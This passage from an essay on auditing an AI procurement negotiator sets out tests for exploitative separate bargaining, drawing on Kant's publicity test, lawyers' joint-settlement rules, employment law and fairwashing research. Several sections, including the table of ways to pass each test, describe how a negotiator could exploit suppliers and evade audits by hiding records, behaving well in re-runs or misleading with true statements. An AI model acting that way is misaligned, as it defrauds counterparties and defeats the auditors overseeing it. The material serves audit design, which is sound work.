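The joint total, however, can mean two things. The lower figure is what the group could have got by refusing together, which is 2 for the plaintiffs. The higher figure adds a share of the surplus from settling. If a trial would cost the company 8, including its own legal fees, any settlement between 2 and 8 suits both sides, and an even split gives the plaintiffs 5. Choosing a figure above 2 requires a theory of fair division, which raises the same difficulties here as in the outcome test. The lower figure needs no such theory and works like the floor in that test, but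 for the whole group.

The group floor can flag deals that pass the outcome test. Suppose, in the example of the three sellers, that A and C both know about the other buyer, which would pay 80 for each lot but will only collect both together. Alone, each seller has an outside option of 50, and the client values each lot at 100. The client's negotiator approaches A first and offers 75. A knows that if it refuses, the client can pay C 81 and leave A with no buyer, so it signs. C then signs at 75 too. Each price splits the gain exactly evenly, but A and C get 150 between them when they could have had 160 by both refusing.

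To run the test, the auditor needs to know which parties affect each other, and how. Five parties that can each sign or refuse produce 32 combinations, and the auditor has to value the ones that matter. Twenty parties produce more than a million, so the auditor will have to group similar parties and count how many sign. The auditor also needs every contract and the order in which the parties signed, so an auditor hired by a single supplier couldn't run the test.

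A small error in estimating what the group could have had can also change the result. If the plaintiffs' trial would cost 4 but the auditor estimates 5, their joint claim seems to be worth only 1, so a settlement totalling just over 1 passes.

When the total does fall short, the auditor should check whether separation was the cause by re-running the negotiation with the parties together. Given what Landeo and Spier found, a shared chat might not be enough, so the stand-ins for the parties should also be able to vote on the whole package or pay each other. A second kind of re-run keeps the parties apart and changes one fact in the negotiator's records, such as whether A has already signed. If the offer to C falls when A has signed, although nothing about C or its goods has changed, the negotiator is taking advantage of C's isolation.

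Like the outcome test, this test ignores the negotiator's explanations, but a more capable negotiator may find connections between the parties that the auditor doesn't know about. In the example, if the negotiator works out from delivery records that A and C need to share a truck, and the auditor never learns of it, the auditor will treat the sellers as independent and pass both deals.

Even then, the auditor can check the order of signing. Boone and colleagues see no good business reason for a company to stagger exclusive contracts over time, so they argue that competition authorities should be on high alert when one does. That goes a little far for procurement, where a client may sensibly approach its preferred supplier first. An AI negotiator can also stagger its offers by minutes, so the auditor would need exact times as well as dates.

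### When bargaining together would be a cartel

The most serious objection to the test is that parties who bargain together may be a cartel. Suppose the client needs only one lot, which it values at 100, and five rival sellers could each supply it at a cost of 50. Competition pushes the price down to about 50. If the sellers agreed not to undercut each other, they could get 75 by splitting the gain evenly with the client. An auditor who used this outcome as the joint total would report that the sellers had lost 25 through separate bargaining. But competition is meant to produce that loss, and competition law generally forbids sellers to make such an agreement.

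Using the group floor avoids this mistake. If all five sellers refused together, they would sell nothing, so the group has no valuable alternative that separate bargaining took away. The plaintiffs do have one, because they can share the cost of a trial, and A and C have one because they can share a truck. In the experiments on exclusive contracts, the buyers would gain by refusing together because a cheaper rival would then enter.

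Some cases are difficult because the group's alternative may have been unlawful. The other buyer might pay A and C 80 only because they had agreed not to compete for its order. The auditor would then have to replace the 80 with the price they would have got as competitors. The law also varies with who is bargaining. In many countries workers can lawfully bargain together through a union, but independent contractors doing similar work often cannot. So the auditor may need to ask a lawyer which alternatives were lawful for the group before calculating what they were worth.

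Even a lawful joint alternative may cost society more than the separate deals. Che and Spier extend their model to plaintiffs who each have private knowledge of their own damage. Suppose each plaintiff's damage is 2.5 with 95% probability and 3.5 with 5% probability, and that a trial costs the plaintiffs 4 together and the company 2. By their formulas, 9.75% of cases go to trial if the plaintiffs coordinate perfectly and 0.25% if the company deals with them separately. Separate dealing also cuts the company's expected bill from about 1.69 to 0.52, which gives it less reason to avoid causing harm. An auditor acting for the plaintiffs can ignore the saved legal costs, but a regulator would have to weigh them against the weaker deterrent.

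## Testing by disclosure: would each party still sign after seeing everything?

A party usually knows better than any auditor what a deal is worth to it, but it lacks the negotiator's information. An auditor can supply that information and ask the party to decide again. Under this disclosure test, a difference in terms is legitimate if the party that did worse would still accept its deal after learning what the others got, why the terms differed, and the relevant facts the negotiator had.

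C would withdraw, because it would learn that it could sell for 80 elsewhere. B might resent learning that A got 90, but it would still sign. It would also learn that A had another buyer while it has none itself, and selling at 75 still earns it 25 more than its cost of 50. The test therefore separates B from C, which a comparison of prices could not do. It also detects the AI's silence that kept C ignorant, whether or not C ever mentioned its belief.

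| Deal | Best real alternative | Still signs after disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| A at 90 | 80 | Yes |
| B at 75 | 50 | Yes |
| C at 75 | 80 | No |
| C at 81 | 80 | Yes |
| B at 51 | 50 | Yes |

"Still accept" has to mean that the party prefers the deal to no deal. After seeing A's price, B would surely ask for more, and if asking for more counted as refusing, almost every deal would fail the test. The auditor also has to ask whether each party would have accepted on the day of signing, since C's other buyer may have gone by the time of the audit.

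On this reading, the test sets the same floor as the outcome test, which is the party's real outside option. The test's advantage is that the party values the deal itself. C knows what delivery to the other buyer would cost it, and a supplier that sees its own delivery record can work out that a late-delivery penalty is a bad bargain. But a price of 81 would pass even though C's informed benchmark is 90, so an auditor who wants to protect C's share of the surplus still needs that benchmark.

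### Kant's test and its problems

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) stresses that this is only a necessary condition, so a rule that passes may still be unjust. The test is also hypothetical, since Kant had in mind an ideal, rational public, and a rule can pass even if nobody ever announces it.

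One of Kant's examples resembles divide-and-conquer offers. A large state wants to absorb a small one that separates parts of its territory. It can't announce this policy, because the smaller states would unite first or other powers would contest the acquisition. Kant took the need for secrecy as a sign that the policy was illegitimate.

John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. They should not depend on some citizens' ignorance of them, they should make clear what people must do, and others should be able to check whether people comply. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so the condition applies to procurement only by analogy. For example, a rule might forbid a negotiator to pay a supplier less than the best price it knows the supplier could get elsewhere. This rule is clear and doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance, but suppliers don't know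 what the negotiator knows, so someone else has to check compliance for them.

G. A. Cohen thought Rawls's condition was too strict. If a husband says his back hurts too much to wash up, nobody can easily verify whether he is doing his share of the housework. Cohen concluded that justice sometimes has to rely on people's good faith. That seems right for a marriage, but a client that profits whenever it underpays has a weaker claim to the same trust.

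The legal philosopher David Luban found a more damaging problem: the result of Kant's test depends on how generally one states the rule. "Pay C 75 because it doesn't know about its other buyer" would fail, but "Pay each supplier the lowest price it will accept" describes the same deal, and any company could publish it. A rule can also be too specific. A client can't announce that it will open at 75 but would go up to 100, yet opening below one's limit is ordinary bargaining. In the encyclopedia's example, the police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but nobody thinks this makes the raid unjust.

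An auditor could choose the level by testing the reason that made the difference to each party's decision. For C, that reason is not knowing about the other buyer, which re-running the negotiation would confirm.

Luban also questioned why a rule that defeats itself in public should be unjust. He suggested that this failure is a sign of injustice only if the public's resistance rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. An auditor can usefully apply the same test to a party's reasons for leaving. C would have a good reason to leave because it has a better offer. If B left only because it couldn't bear A getting more, its refusal would show very little about the client's conduct.

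The filter also helps with a case suggested by the work of Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian. He argued that some acts are right only while they stay rare, so it may be right to do them secretly and wrong to recommend them openly. Suppose the client pays B early because B is in real trouble. If every supplier heard about it, many would falsely claim to be in trouble too, and the client might have to stop. The arrangement has to stay secret only because other suppliers would lie, and that is no reason to condemn it.

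A client can sometimes publish the rule its negotiator follows while keeping the facts secret. American agencies, for example, may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. They can defend this general rule in public, even though explaining a particular refusal would give the secret away. A client could announce that its negotiator won't tell one supplier about another's alternatives. It would be harder to announce that its negotiator profits when suppliers overlook their own alternatives, because suppliers would then look for them.

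### Who sees the information

The test can take three forms. In the first, the parties see the information and decide for themselves whether they would still sign. This gives the best evidence, since nobody has to guess what B or C would have done, but it exposes everyone's secrets, and some negotiations could hardly proceed on these terms. Novak (2025), in an article on Kant's idea of publicity, calls international negotiation notoriously incompatible with publicity.

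In the second form, a trusted auditor sees everything and judges whether each party would still sign. A's alternative stays confidential, but the auditor now needs to know what each party values. It could easily miss C's delivery cost, or overvalue a sale that B's owner would rather not make. The auditor can reduce these mistakes by first asking each party about its costs and preferences, though a party that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate.

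In the third form, the auditor judges whether a sensible, informed party would sign. An auditor can approximate this by giving the negotiator's files to an AI stand-in for C, which must accept or refuse the actual terms. This is easier than re-running the whole negotiation, because the stand-in doesn't have to bargain. The auditor can also show it everything, including that the client values the goods at 100, without strengthening the real C's bargaining position. But the stand-in only predicts C's answer, and it might accept terms C would have refused if they included anything unusual, such as a long commitment or a change of product.

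### The rule for lawyers with several clients

American lawyers must already use the first form when they settle the claims of two or more clients together. New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *ABA Opinion 06-438* explains that, under Rule 1.8(g) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, the lawyer may take part only if each client gives informed consent in a signed document after learning about all the claims and each person's part in the settlement.

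The opinion, issued in 2006, spells out what this means. According to the Orange County Bar Association, each client must learn:

- the total amount of the settlement
- the existence and nature of all the claims and defences
- what every other client will pay or receive
- the lawyer's total fees and costs
- how the clients will divide those costs.

The rule exists because a joint settlement lets people trade strong claims against weak ones. Advocate Magazine's *Ethics issues in mass-tort litigation settlements* explains that defendants may assume the weak claims dilute the strong ones, and plaintiffs may assume the strong claims add value to the weak ones. A badly injured client could subsidize a slightly injured one without knowing it. With the full list of payments, that client can compare the injuries and object.

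Suppose one lawyer represents the two plaintiffs who each suffered 3 units of damage, and the company proposes a joint settlement of just over 1 for the first and nothing for the second. The lawyer would have to show both figures to both plaintiffs, and the second could refuse to sign. In Che and Spier's model, this kind of veto is enough for the plaintiffs to recover the full 2. But the disclosure rule may not apply if the company offers the first plaintiff a separate deal that doesn't depend on the second.

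Lawyers can't easily avoid asking each client about a settlement. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *City of New York Bar Issues Formal Opinion That Jointly Represented Clients* reports that the city's bar committee said clients may not hand the decision to their lawyer in advance or agree to follow a majority vote. The committee thought informed consent to such an advance waiver was almost a contradiction in terms, because a client can't be informed about a settlement that doesn't exist yet.

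Under a strict veto, one client out of hundreds can block a good settlement, or threaten to block it to get a larger share. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law of Aggregate Litigation* therefore proposed letting clients settle without a unanimous vote. Morgan (2012) acknowledges the practical concerns behind the proposal but concludes that it doesn't adequately protect the values behind the existing rule.

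Some places let a trusted third person apply the test instead. JAMS's *Ethical Challenges of Aggregate* notes that Ohio and New York exclude court-approved settlements from the rule, so in effect a judge applies the second form of the test. The 2006 opinion also doesn't cover certified class actions, according to ABA Journal's *We're in This Together*.

Rule 1.8(g) would suit an AI negotiator that represents all the parties. But in ordinary procurement the AI negotiates against the suppliers, and neither A nor B has agreed to share its terms with the other. The rule shows that full disclosure can work among people who have chosen a common representative, but it doesn't show that a buyer should impose it on its suppliers.

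### Secrets and hold-outs

A's alternative is A's own information, and A could lose that alternative if C heard about it. Suppliers would also stop mentioning such facts if they expected the negotiator to pass them on, and the negotiator would then be less able to accommodate anyone.

But to apply the test, C needs to know only that it could sell for 80, not A's name, costs or price. If even that would reveal too much, the auditor can judge on C's behalf and require a price of at least 80. The objection therefore limits what the parties may see, but not what the auditor may see.

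Actual disclosure also gives B a reason to hold out for A's price, either as a tactic or because 75 seems insulting next to 90. Buyers in the exclusion experiments turned down tiny payments, so the second reason is realistic. If B must make a final choice between 75 and no deal, holding out no longer works as a tactic, but B may still refuse out of resentment. The auditor can avoid both problems by judging hypothetically whether B would sign, but may then dismiss a real objection as resentment.

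### How transparency affected pay

Open terms can also make the parties worse off on average. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, modelled workers who bargain individually with an employer, where neither side knows everything about the other. They found that transparency reduces workers' individual bargaining power and lowers average wages. Microeconomic Insights' *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* explains that when pay is secret, an employer may give a raise to one worker it fears losing. When pay is public, the employer refuses because everyone else would want a raise too, and the worker knows the refusal is serious.

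The same thing could happen to A and B. Suppose they are the only sellers. With secret prices, A gets 90 and B gets 75, and the client gains 35. If B can see A's price and insists on matching it, each extra unit the client pays A costs it two, because it must pay B the same. The client can then credibly cap each price at just over 80. B gains about 5, A loses about 10, and the client's gain rises to almost 40.

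To test the model, Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson studied US state laws that protect workers' right to ask about their colleagues' salaries. According to Marginal Revolution's *Do pay transparency laws raise wages?* (2023), they covered 13 laws passed between 2004 and 2016. In a 2021 version of the paper, they report that wages fell by about 2% overall. As the model predicts, the effect was smaller where workers had little individual bargaining power, for example because a union negotiated for everyone.

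*Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019) used data from online markets for temporary, low-skill jobs. Wages were more equal but lower under pay transparency. Employers hired more people, and their profits rose by 27% in a field experiment.

Pay transparency reduced some inequalities. According to figures quoted by Marginal Revolution, the gender pay gap narrowed by 20–30% among Canadian university professors after salary-disclosure laws, and by 13% in Denmark, though only because the Danish law curbed men's wages.

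These results seem to conflict with Halac and colleagues' model, in which a firm pays less in total when offers are secret, but the two papers describe different ways of saving money. The firm in that model benefits because workers don't know what the others will do, while here it benefits because they can all see what a generous deal would lead to. An auditor who discloses the terms should find out which effect is likely to be larger. I suspect that in procurement it will usually be the effect of visibility, since suppliers mostly bargain over their own price.

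The pay studies also measured the effect of seeing other people's wages. Telling C about its own other buyer is a different kind of disclosure and doesn't oblige the client to raise anyone else's price.

### Published concrete prices in Denmark

Who sees the information matters as much as what is disclosed. In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices customers actually paid for ready-mixed concrete. Producers had public list prices but gave large confidential discounts, and the authority hoped that buyers would use the figures to shop around. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) examines the effects of publication.

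The authority collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions. Within a year of the first publication on 8 April 1994, average prices for those grades had risen by 15–20%, while general inflation was 1–2%. The change was clearest around the city of Aarhus, where prices at four plants rose by 20–25% between April and July. Prices at these plants had varied by up to 30% around their average, and that variation fell to about 2–4%.

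Albaek and colleagues think publication helped the producers stop competing. A secret discount wins customers because rivals don't know to match it. Once rivals can see the discount, there is little point in offering one. Concrete was especially suited to this because it can travel only about twenty miles and a typical customer had fewer than five plants to choose from.

The researchers checked other explanations for the price rise. Construction was recovering, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and the industry had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and the price of cement fell. Concrete prices also rose less in the other two regions, where the plants whose prices were published competed less directly with each other. However, the researchers had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where prices weren't published,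 so they couldn't rule out every other cause. The authority stopped publishing prices in December 1996.

If A, B and C regularly saw each other's prices, they might behave like the concrete producers, and the client would pay more. Showing the terms to rival buyers could instead hurt the sellers, since a buyer ready to pay C 80 might offer 76 after seeing that C had accepted 75. Neither problem arises if the auditor privately tells C what C could get elsewhere. The Danish case is therefore strong evidence against publishing everyone's terms, but weak evidence against telling one party about its own position.

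### Promising everyone the best terms

A most-favoured-party clause seems to offer the benefits of disclosure without any actual disclosure. The client promises a party terms at least as good as any other party's, so that party need not worry about what the others got.

*Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* (McAfee and Schwartz, 1994) studies a supplier that sells to competing firms under separate contracts. Each firm fears that the supplier will later renegotiate a rival's contract at its expense. The paper shows that nondiscrimination clauses generally can't prevent this.

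For example, suppose an ingredient costs its supplier nothing to make, and two competing shops have each committed to pay a fixed fee of 9 plus 3 per unit. The retail price is 12 minus the total number of units the shops sell. Each shop sells 3 units at a price of 6 and just covers its payments to the supplier, who earns 36 in total.

The supplier then gives the first shop a new contract, with a fee of 24 and no charge per unit. The first shop expands to 5 units, the second cuts back to 2, and the retail price falls to 5. The first shop makes 1, the second loses 5, and the supplier earns 39. The second shop's clause entitles it to the new contract too, but if it switched, both shops would sell 4 units at a price of 4, and the second shop would lose 8 instead of 5.

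The second shop can see both contracts but still has no good response. A right to cancel if the first shop's contract changed would have protected it better than a right to copy that contract. When deals differ only in price, the right to copy works as promised, but it makes the price uniform, so the client might drop A to avoid paying everyone more.

### Deals that survive full disclosure

The problems with secrets, hold-outs and published prices mostly limit who should see what. B's deal at 51 raises a more basic problem, because B would still sign after reading every file the negotiator has. Kant made the general point when he wrote that a power with clear superiority has no need to conceal its plans. As in the outcome test, objecting to 51 requires a view about fair shares, which disclosure can't provide.

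Exploitation through separate bargaining can also survive disclosure. Che and Spier's plaintiffs can see both offers and still lose, and so can A and C when the other buyer will only collect both their lots together. Knowing the plan doesn't always lead the weaker parties to unite, although Kant assumed it would for small states facing a large one. To catch this, the auditor has to ask whether the parties would accept the whole set of deals if they could vote on it together.

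The test can also fail if a negotiator more capable than the auditor prepares the disclosure. In a system that runs 2,000 negotiations at once, "everything" could mean millions of words, and C would never find the line about its other buyer. The negotiator could also point out the line and then persuade C, truthfully, that new buyers often pay late. The auditor should therefore choose the facts, present them without the negotiator, and get C's answer before the negotiator can reply. Even then, the test fails if the negotiator worked out that C had another buyer and left no record of having done so.

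An auditor can run this test on a sample of deals. Out of 2,000 suppliers, the auditor could pick 100 at random and privately tell each one about its own position just before it signs. If 10 withdrew, probably between 5% and 18% of all 2,000 deals would fail the test. The negotiator must not learn which suppliers are in the sample until it has made its final offers, or it could save its best terms for them.

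## Combining the tests: error rates, burden of proof and a negotiator that adapts

An auditor with several imperfect tests has to decide how to combine them and who should lose when the results are unclear. Suppose a client's negotiator has made 1,000 deals, and the auditor has to find the 50 that are exploitative.

A very strict test would flag every deal that pays a supplier less than the best price anyone got for the same goods. Suppose it catches 48 of the 50 exploitative deals but also flags 60% of the fair ones. The auditor then has 618 flagged deals, of which only about one in thirteen is exploitative. The client can't defend 618 deals one by one, so it will probably offer everybody identical terms. B would lose its early payment, and A might lose the sale.

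A very lax test would flag only deals in which the negotiator provably lied about a material fact. It might catch 5 of 50 exploitative deals and wrongly flag one fair deal. Five of its six findings would be right, but it would miss 45 exploitative deals, including C's if the negotiator had kept quiet rather than lied. A negotiator that stopped telling provable lies would pass every time.

### Two moderate tests

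A test that catches 80% of exploitative deals and wrongly flags 10% of fair ones would flag 40 of the 50 exploitative deals and 95 of the 950 fair ones. Only about 30% of the 135 flagged deals would be exploitative, even though the test classifies at least 80% of each kind correctly, because fair deals are so much more common.

The auditor then applies a second test to those 135 deals. This test catches 90% of exploitative deals and wrongly flags 10% of fair ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first test. It flags 36 of the 40 exploitative deals and between 9 and 10 of the 95 fair ones, so about 46 deals remain, 79% of them exploitative. But the auditor now misses 14 of the 50 exploitative deals, 10 in the first test and 4 in the second.

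The auditor could also flag every deal that fails either test, which gives very different results:

| Deals the auditor flags | Number flagged | Exploitative deals among them | Exploitative deals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the first test | 135 | 40 (30%) | 10 |
| Fail the second test | 140 | 45 (32%) | 5 |
| Fail both | About 46 | 36 (79%) | 14 |
| Fail either | About 230 | 49 (21%) | 1 |

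An auditor can reasonably question a deal that fails either test, since almost every exploitative deal fails at least one, but failing a test would be a very poor reason to fine anyone.

These results also depend on how common exploitation is. If 5 of the 1,000 deals were exploitative, 27% of the deals that failed both tests would be exploitative, compared with 95% if 200 were. The auditor can estimate the true number by thoroughly investigating a random sample of deals. Finding 5 exploitative deals in a sample of 100 would suggest a rate between 2% and 11%.

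### When the tests share their evidence

The 79% figure assumes that fair deals that fail the first test are no more likely than other fair deals to fail the second. That may well be false. A supplier of unusual goods could look underpaid in a comparison because nobody else sells quite the same thing, and look underpaid again in a re-run because the AI stand-in can't assess the goods properly. If half of the 95 false alarms also failed the second test, about 84 deals would remain and only 43% of them would be exploitative.

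Shared errors do more damage among the missed cases, because one negotiator produces nearly all the evidence. For example, the auditor needs the record of C's other buyer to work out C's outside option for the outcome test, to match C with A for the comparison, and to inform C in a re-run. The auditor also needs it to notice that C's stated belief was false, and to tell C the truth before asking whether it would still sign. If the record is missing, C's deal passes all of these tests. If such records are missing for 20 of the 50 exploitative deals, an auditor who relies on the client's files will miss all 20, however many tests are added.

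Xie points out that if AI agents bargaining over a price rely on the same data, they disagree less about what the goods are worth, but they can also make the same mistake.

At least one test should therefore use evidence that the negotiator didn't produce. The auditor could pick 30 suppliers at random, ask other buyers what they would have paid for those suppliers' goods, and compare the answers with the negotiator's files. If the auditor easily finds buyers that the files don't mention, the other test results deserve much less trust. The outside evidence will also contain errors, since a buyer may name a higher price than it would have paid, but the negotiator won't have caused them.

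### A screen, a reason and a check

An auditor can't investigate every deal thoroughly. If a full check takes one working day, one person would need about four years to check 1,000 deals, but about six months to check the 135 deals that failed the first test. This suggests a process with three stages.

The first stage is a quick screen of all the deals. A program can compare terms on a list of features fixed in advance, look for contradictions between channels, and compare what each party said it believed with the negotiator's records. The auditor should also review a random sample of the deals that pass. If 10 of 865 passed deals were exploitative, a random sample of 100 would have a 71% chance of including at least one. Random sampling also prevents a negotiator from ensuring that a deal escapes review just by learning to pass the screen.

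In the second stage, the client has to give a reason for the terms of each selected deal. The negotiator should record this reason when the deal closes, before it knows which prices look suspicious. The reason should be specific enough that someone else could work out roughly the same price from it. "A had another buyer at 80, and we split the remaining 20 evenly" meets this standard, but "market conditions" doesn't.

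The client has only a few possible answers about C. It could say that C had no other buyer, but that is false. It could truthfully say that C knew of no other buyer, but C's ignorance is not an acceptable reason for a lower price. It could say that B accepted the same price, but that doesn't explain why C, which had a better alternative, should have accepted it.

In the third stage, the auditor checks the reason against the informed benchmark. C's price is 15 below its benchmark. If the auditor has repeated the re-runs, that gap is too large to be chance, so the deal fails. B's price matches its benchmark.

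An auditor should never clear a deal only because the client gave a good reason for it. The reason is useful mainly because the auditor then knows what to look for. Once the client has written that C had no other buyer, the auditor can stop examining C's delivery record and phone buyers instead.

### Three steps in employment law

American employment law has long used a similar sequence. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII can also prohibit a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, which lawyers call disparate impact. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance.

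The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the act. The text in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* divides the burden of proof as follows:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative practice. The alternative has to work as well and have less impact.

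The first two steps correspond to the screen and the reason. The third differs more, because the auditor has to propose a better policy for the negotiator. C couldn't do this, since it sees only its own conversation. The law also compares groups, which an individual supplier can't do, and five suppliers are too few for a reliable comparison.

Under the statute, a complainant normally has to identify the practice that caused the harm, but a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. An auditor could do the same when it's unclear whether a low price came from the model's training, its instructions or its notes. The statute also says that business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. An auditor could similarly decide that a good reason for a price doesn't excuse a lie told to get it.

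The Justice Department now disputes how the EEOC has applied this law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. In one of its examples, white firefighters in New Haven did better than others on an objective promotion exam. The city could keep the results and risk a lawsuit, or throw them out because of the candidates' race. Under the opinion's approach, unequal effects would count only as evidence of likely intent, and an employer would need to show only that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

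The constitutional argument does not apply to what a company pays its suppliers, but the argument about incentives does. A client that expects trouble over every gap in prices will remove the gaps, so the strict test stops it from paying suppliers different prices at all. This is a good reason for an auditor not to condemn a deal at the first stage.

But the proposed fix would be far too weak for an audit. Paying C 75 is a rational way to buy cheaply, and so is nearly every other form of exploitation. Looking for intent wouldn't help much either, since an AI negotiator may have none that an auditor could find. The client's reason has to justify this party's price, not just show that low prices are good for business.

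### Who loses when doubt remains

Some deals will remain unclear even after three stages, and one side has to lose those cases. Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, the duty to offer some evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court gave employers only the burden of production at the second step, so an employee who couldn't disprove the employer's justification lost on that point. Congress reversed that rule in 1991.

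The burden of proof is just as unsettled in housing law. According to National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026), a 2013 federal rule made the defendant prove that its practice was necessary, and a 2020 rule made the plaintiff prove that it was unnecessary. In January 2026, the housing department proposed to withdraw its rules on the subject and leave the question to the courts.

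Suppose 60 deals remain in doubt and 10 of them are exploitative. If the client has to show that a deal was fair, it loses all 60 cases, including the 50 fair deals. If the auditor has to prove exploitation, all 60 deals pass, including the 10 exploitative ones. Putting the burden on the client makes sense only if missing an exploitative deal is more than five times as bad as condemning a fair one.

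That depends on what happens after an auditor judges a deal exploitative. If the client only has to raise the price to the benchmark, a false alarm transfers a few units from the client to the supplier. If the client faces a large fine or a ban on using the negotiator, a false alarm harms it much more. An auditor could therefore resolve doubt against the client when the remedy is a price increase, but require proof of exploitation before recommending a penalty.

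Putting some of the burden of proof on the client is also practical, because the client controls the records and can easily settle many doubts that an auditor can't. If missing records helped the client, it would have an incentive to keep fewer of them.

But suppliers may end up worse off. A client that expects to lose unclear cases will avoid suppliers whose deals are hard to explain, and these are likely to be firms that are new, sell unusual products or are in financial trouble. A top-up of 5 for B is worth little if the client stops buying from firms like B.

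### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces this risk. It is a promise that anyone who takes specified steps will not be liable, or will at least have a recognized defence. For example, federal guidelines adopted in 1978 set out how American employers could show that a hiring test with a disparate impact was valid. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes this as a safe harbour, and notes that withdrawing the guidelines would remove it while employers could still be held liable. On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of the guidelines to the White House for review, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

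The best safe harbours for a client protect conduct that benefits suppliers even if the client's only motive is to avoid an audit. One might cover any deal that pays a supplier at least the best price the supplier could get elsewhere, based on all the information in the client's system. Another might cover a late-delivery clause if the client first told the supplier how much it would have paid in penalties on last year's deliveries.

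It would be much worse to give the client a safe harbour whenever its negotiator had recorded a reason for each difference in terms. The negotiator would then record convincing reasons and keep paying C 75.

Even a good safe harbour lets some objectionable deals through. The rule would protect C at 80 but not at its informed benchmark of 90, and B could still get 51. An auditor might accept this because the rule is easy to check, and use the time saved on deals outside the harbour.

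The auditor will also want to change the rules as negotiators learn to get around them, without punishing people for past compliance. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers who followed the EEOC's former guidelines in good faith could use that as a defence even if the commission later changed its position. An auditor could similarly protect deals made under an old safe harbour and apply the new one only to later deals.

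### Once the negotiator knows the criteria

For an audit to be fair, auditors have to publish its rules, so the negotiator will know them. It may also learn them without being told, if training rewards it for profitable deals that pass. It can adapt to every test to some extent.

| Test | How a negotiator could pass and still exploit | What the auditor needs in response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain | Leave an outside option out of the file | Prices from sources outside the client |
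| Comparison of parties | Give all similar parties the same bad terms | A standard other than another party's deal |
| Information used | Behave well in re-runs, or respond to a cue that nobody has named | Evidence from real deals |
| Statements | Say only true things and steer parties away from awkward questions | Knowledge of what each party believed |
| Effect on the group | Use links between parties that the auditor hasn't noticed | A list of who affects whom |
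| Disclosure | Pay slightly more than the outside option | A view about fair shares |

The most robust checks don't require the auditor to understand the negotiator's strategy. If a supplier got 75 and another buyer confirms in writing that it would have paid 80 on the same day, the auditor doesn't need to know how the negotiator talked the supplier into 75. It is almost as easy to check contradictory claims and exact signing times, or to question the supplier privately once the auditor has found the relevant fact.

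Other checks require the auditor to first guess which trait the negotiator responds to, which suppliers could have acted together, or which true sentence misled somebody. A more capable negotiator has the advantage in all of them. These checks can still produce useful leads, but passing them shouldn't count for much in the client's favour.

The auditor can publish the rules and keep the sample secret. A negotiator that knows the price floor but not which deals will be checked has to respect the floor in every deal or risk being caught. This deters underpayment only if the penalty is large enough. If the auditor checks one deal in ten and the penalty is a top-up of 15, a client that underpays C by 15 loses only 1.5 on average, so underpaying is still very profitable. To remove the profit, the penalty would have to be at least 150 for each deal caught. Penalties that large conflict with using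 gentle remedies in doubtful cases, so the auditor needs some cases where the evidence is clear enough to make a heavy penalty fair.

### How companies can deceive an audit

Researchers call it fairwashing when a company makes an unfair system look fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of a platform that uses a lenient content-moderation model during an audit and returns to a stricter, possibly biased one afterwards. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other methods, including attaching fair-looking explanations to unfair decisions and giving the auditor a biased sample.

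An auditor who relies on a single interface run by the company can't detect this. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves it for a company that knows the auditor's questions and the figure the auditor will calculate from the answers. The company returns its honest answers if they meet the standard and otherwise substitutes answers that do. Either way, the auditor sees a pass and learns only that the interface complies.

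The company may not need to change many answers to hide a gap between groups. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that the number depends on the size of the gap and the size of the smallest group in the audit. Suppose an auditor compares how often the system approves 20 small suppliers and 180 large ones. Each changed answer about a small supplier moves that group's approval rate by 5 percentage points, so the company can hide a 15-point gap by changing three answers.

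One defence is to include cases where the auditor already knows the true answer. The auditor could ask some suppliers for copies of their contracts, then check whether the client hands over the same versions. If the auditor knows 20 of the 200 answers, chosen at random, and the company can't tell which, the chance of catching at least one of the three changes is about 27%. If the auditor instead knows 10 of the 20 answers about small firms, where the company has most reason to cheat, the chance is 89%.

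The paper proposes an oblivious audit, in which the company can't tell which cases the auditor is checking and so can't tailor its changes to them. An auditor can get much the same effect by choosing contracts at random after the negotiator has signed them, as long as the client has to hand over the whole set before it learns which ones were chosen.

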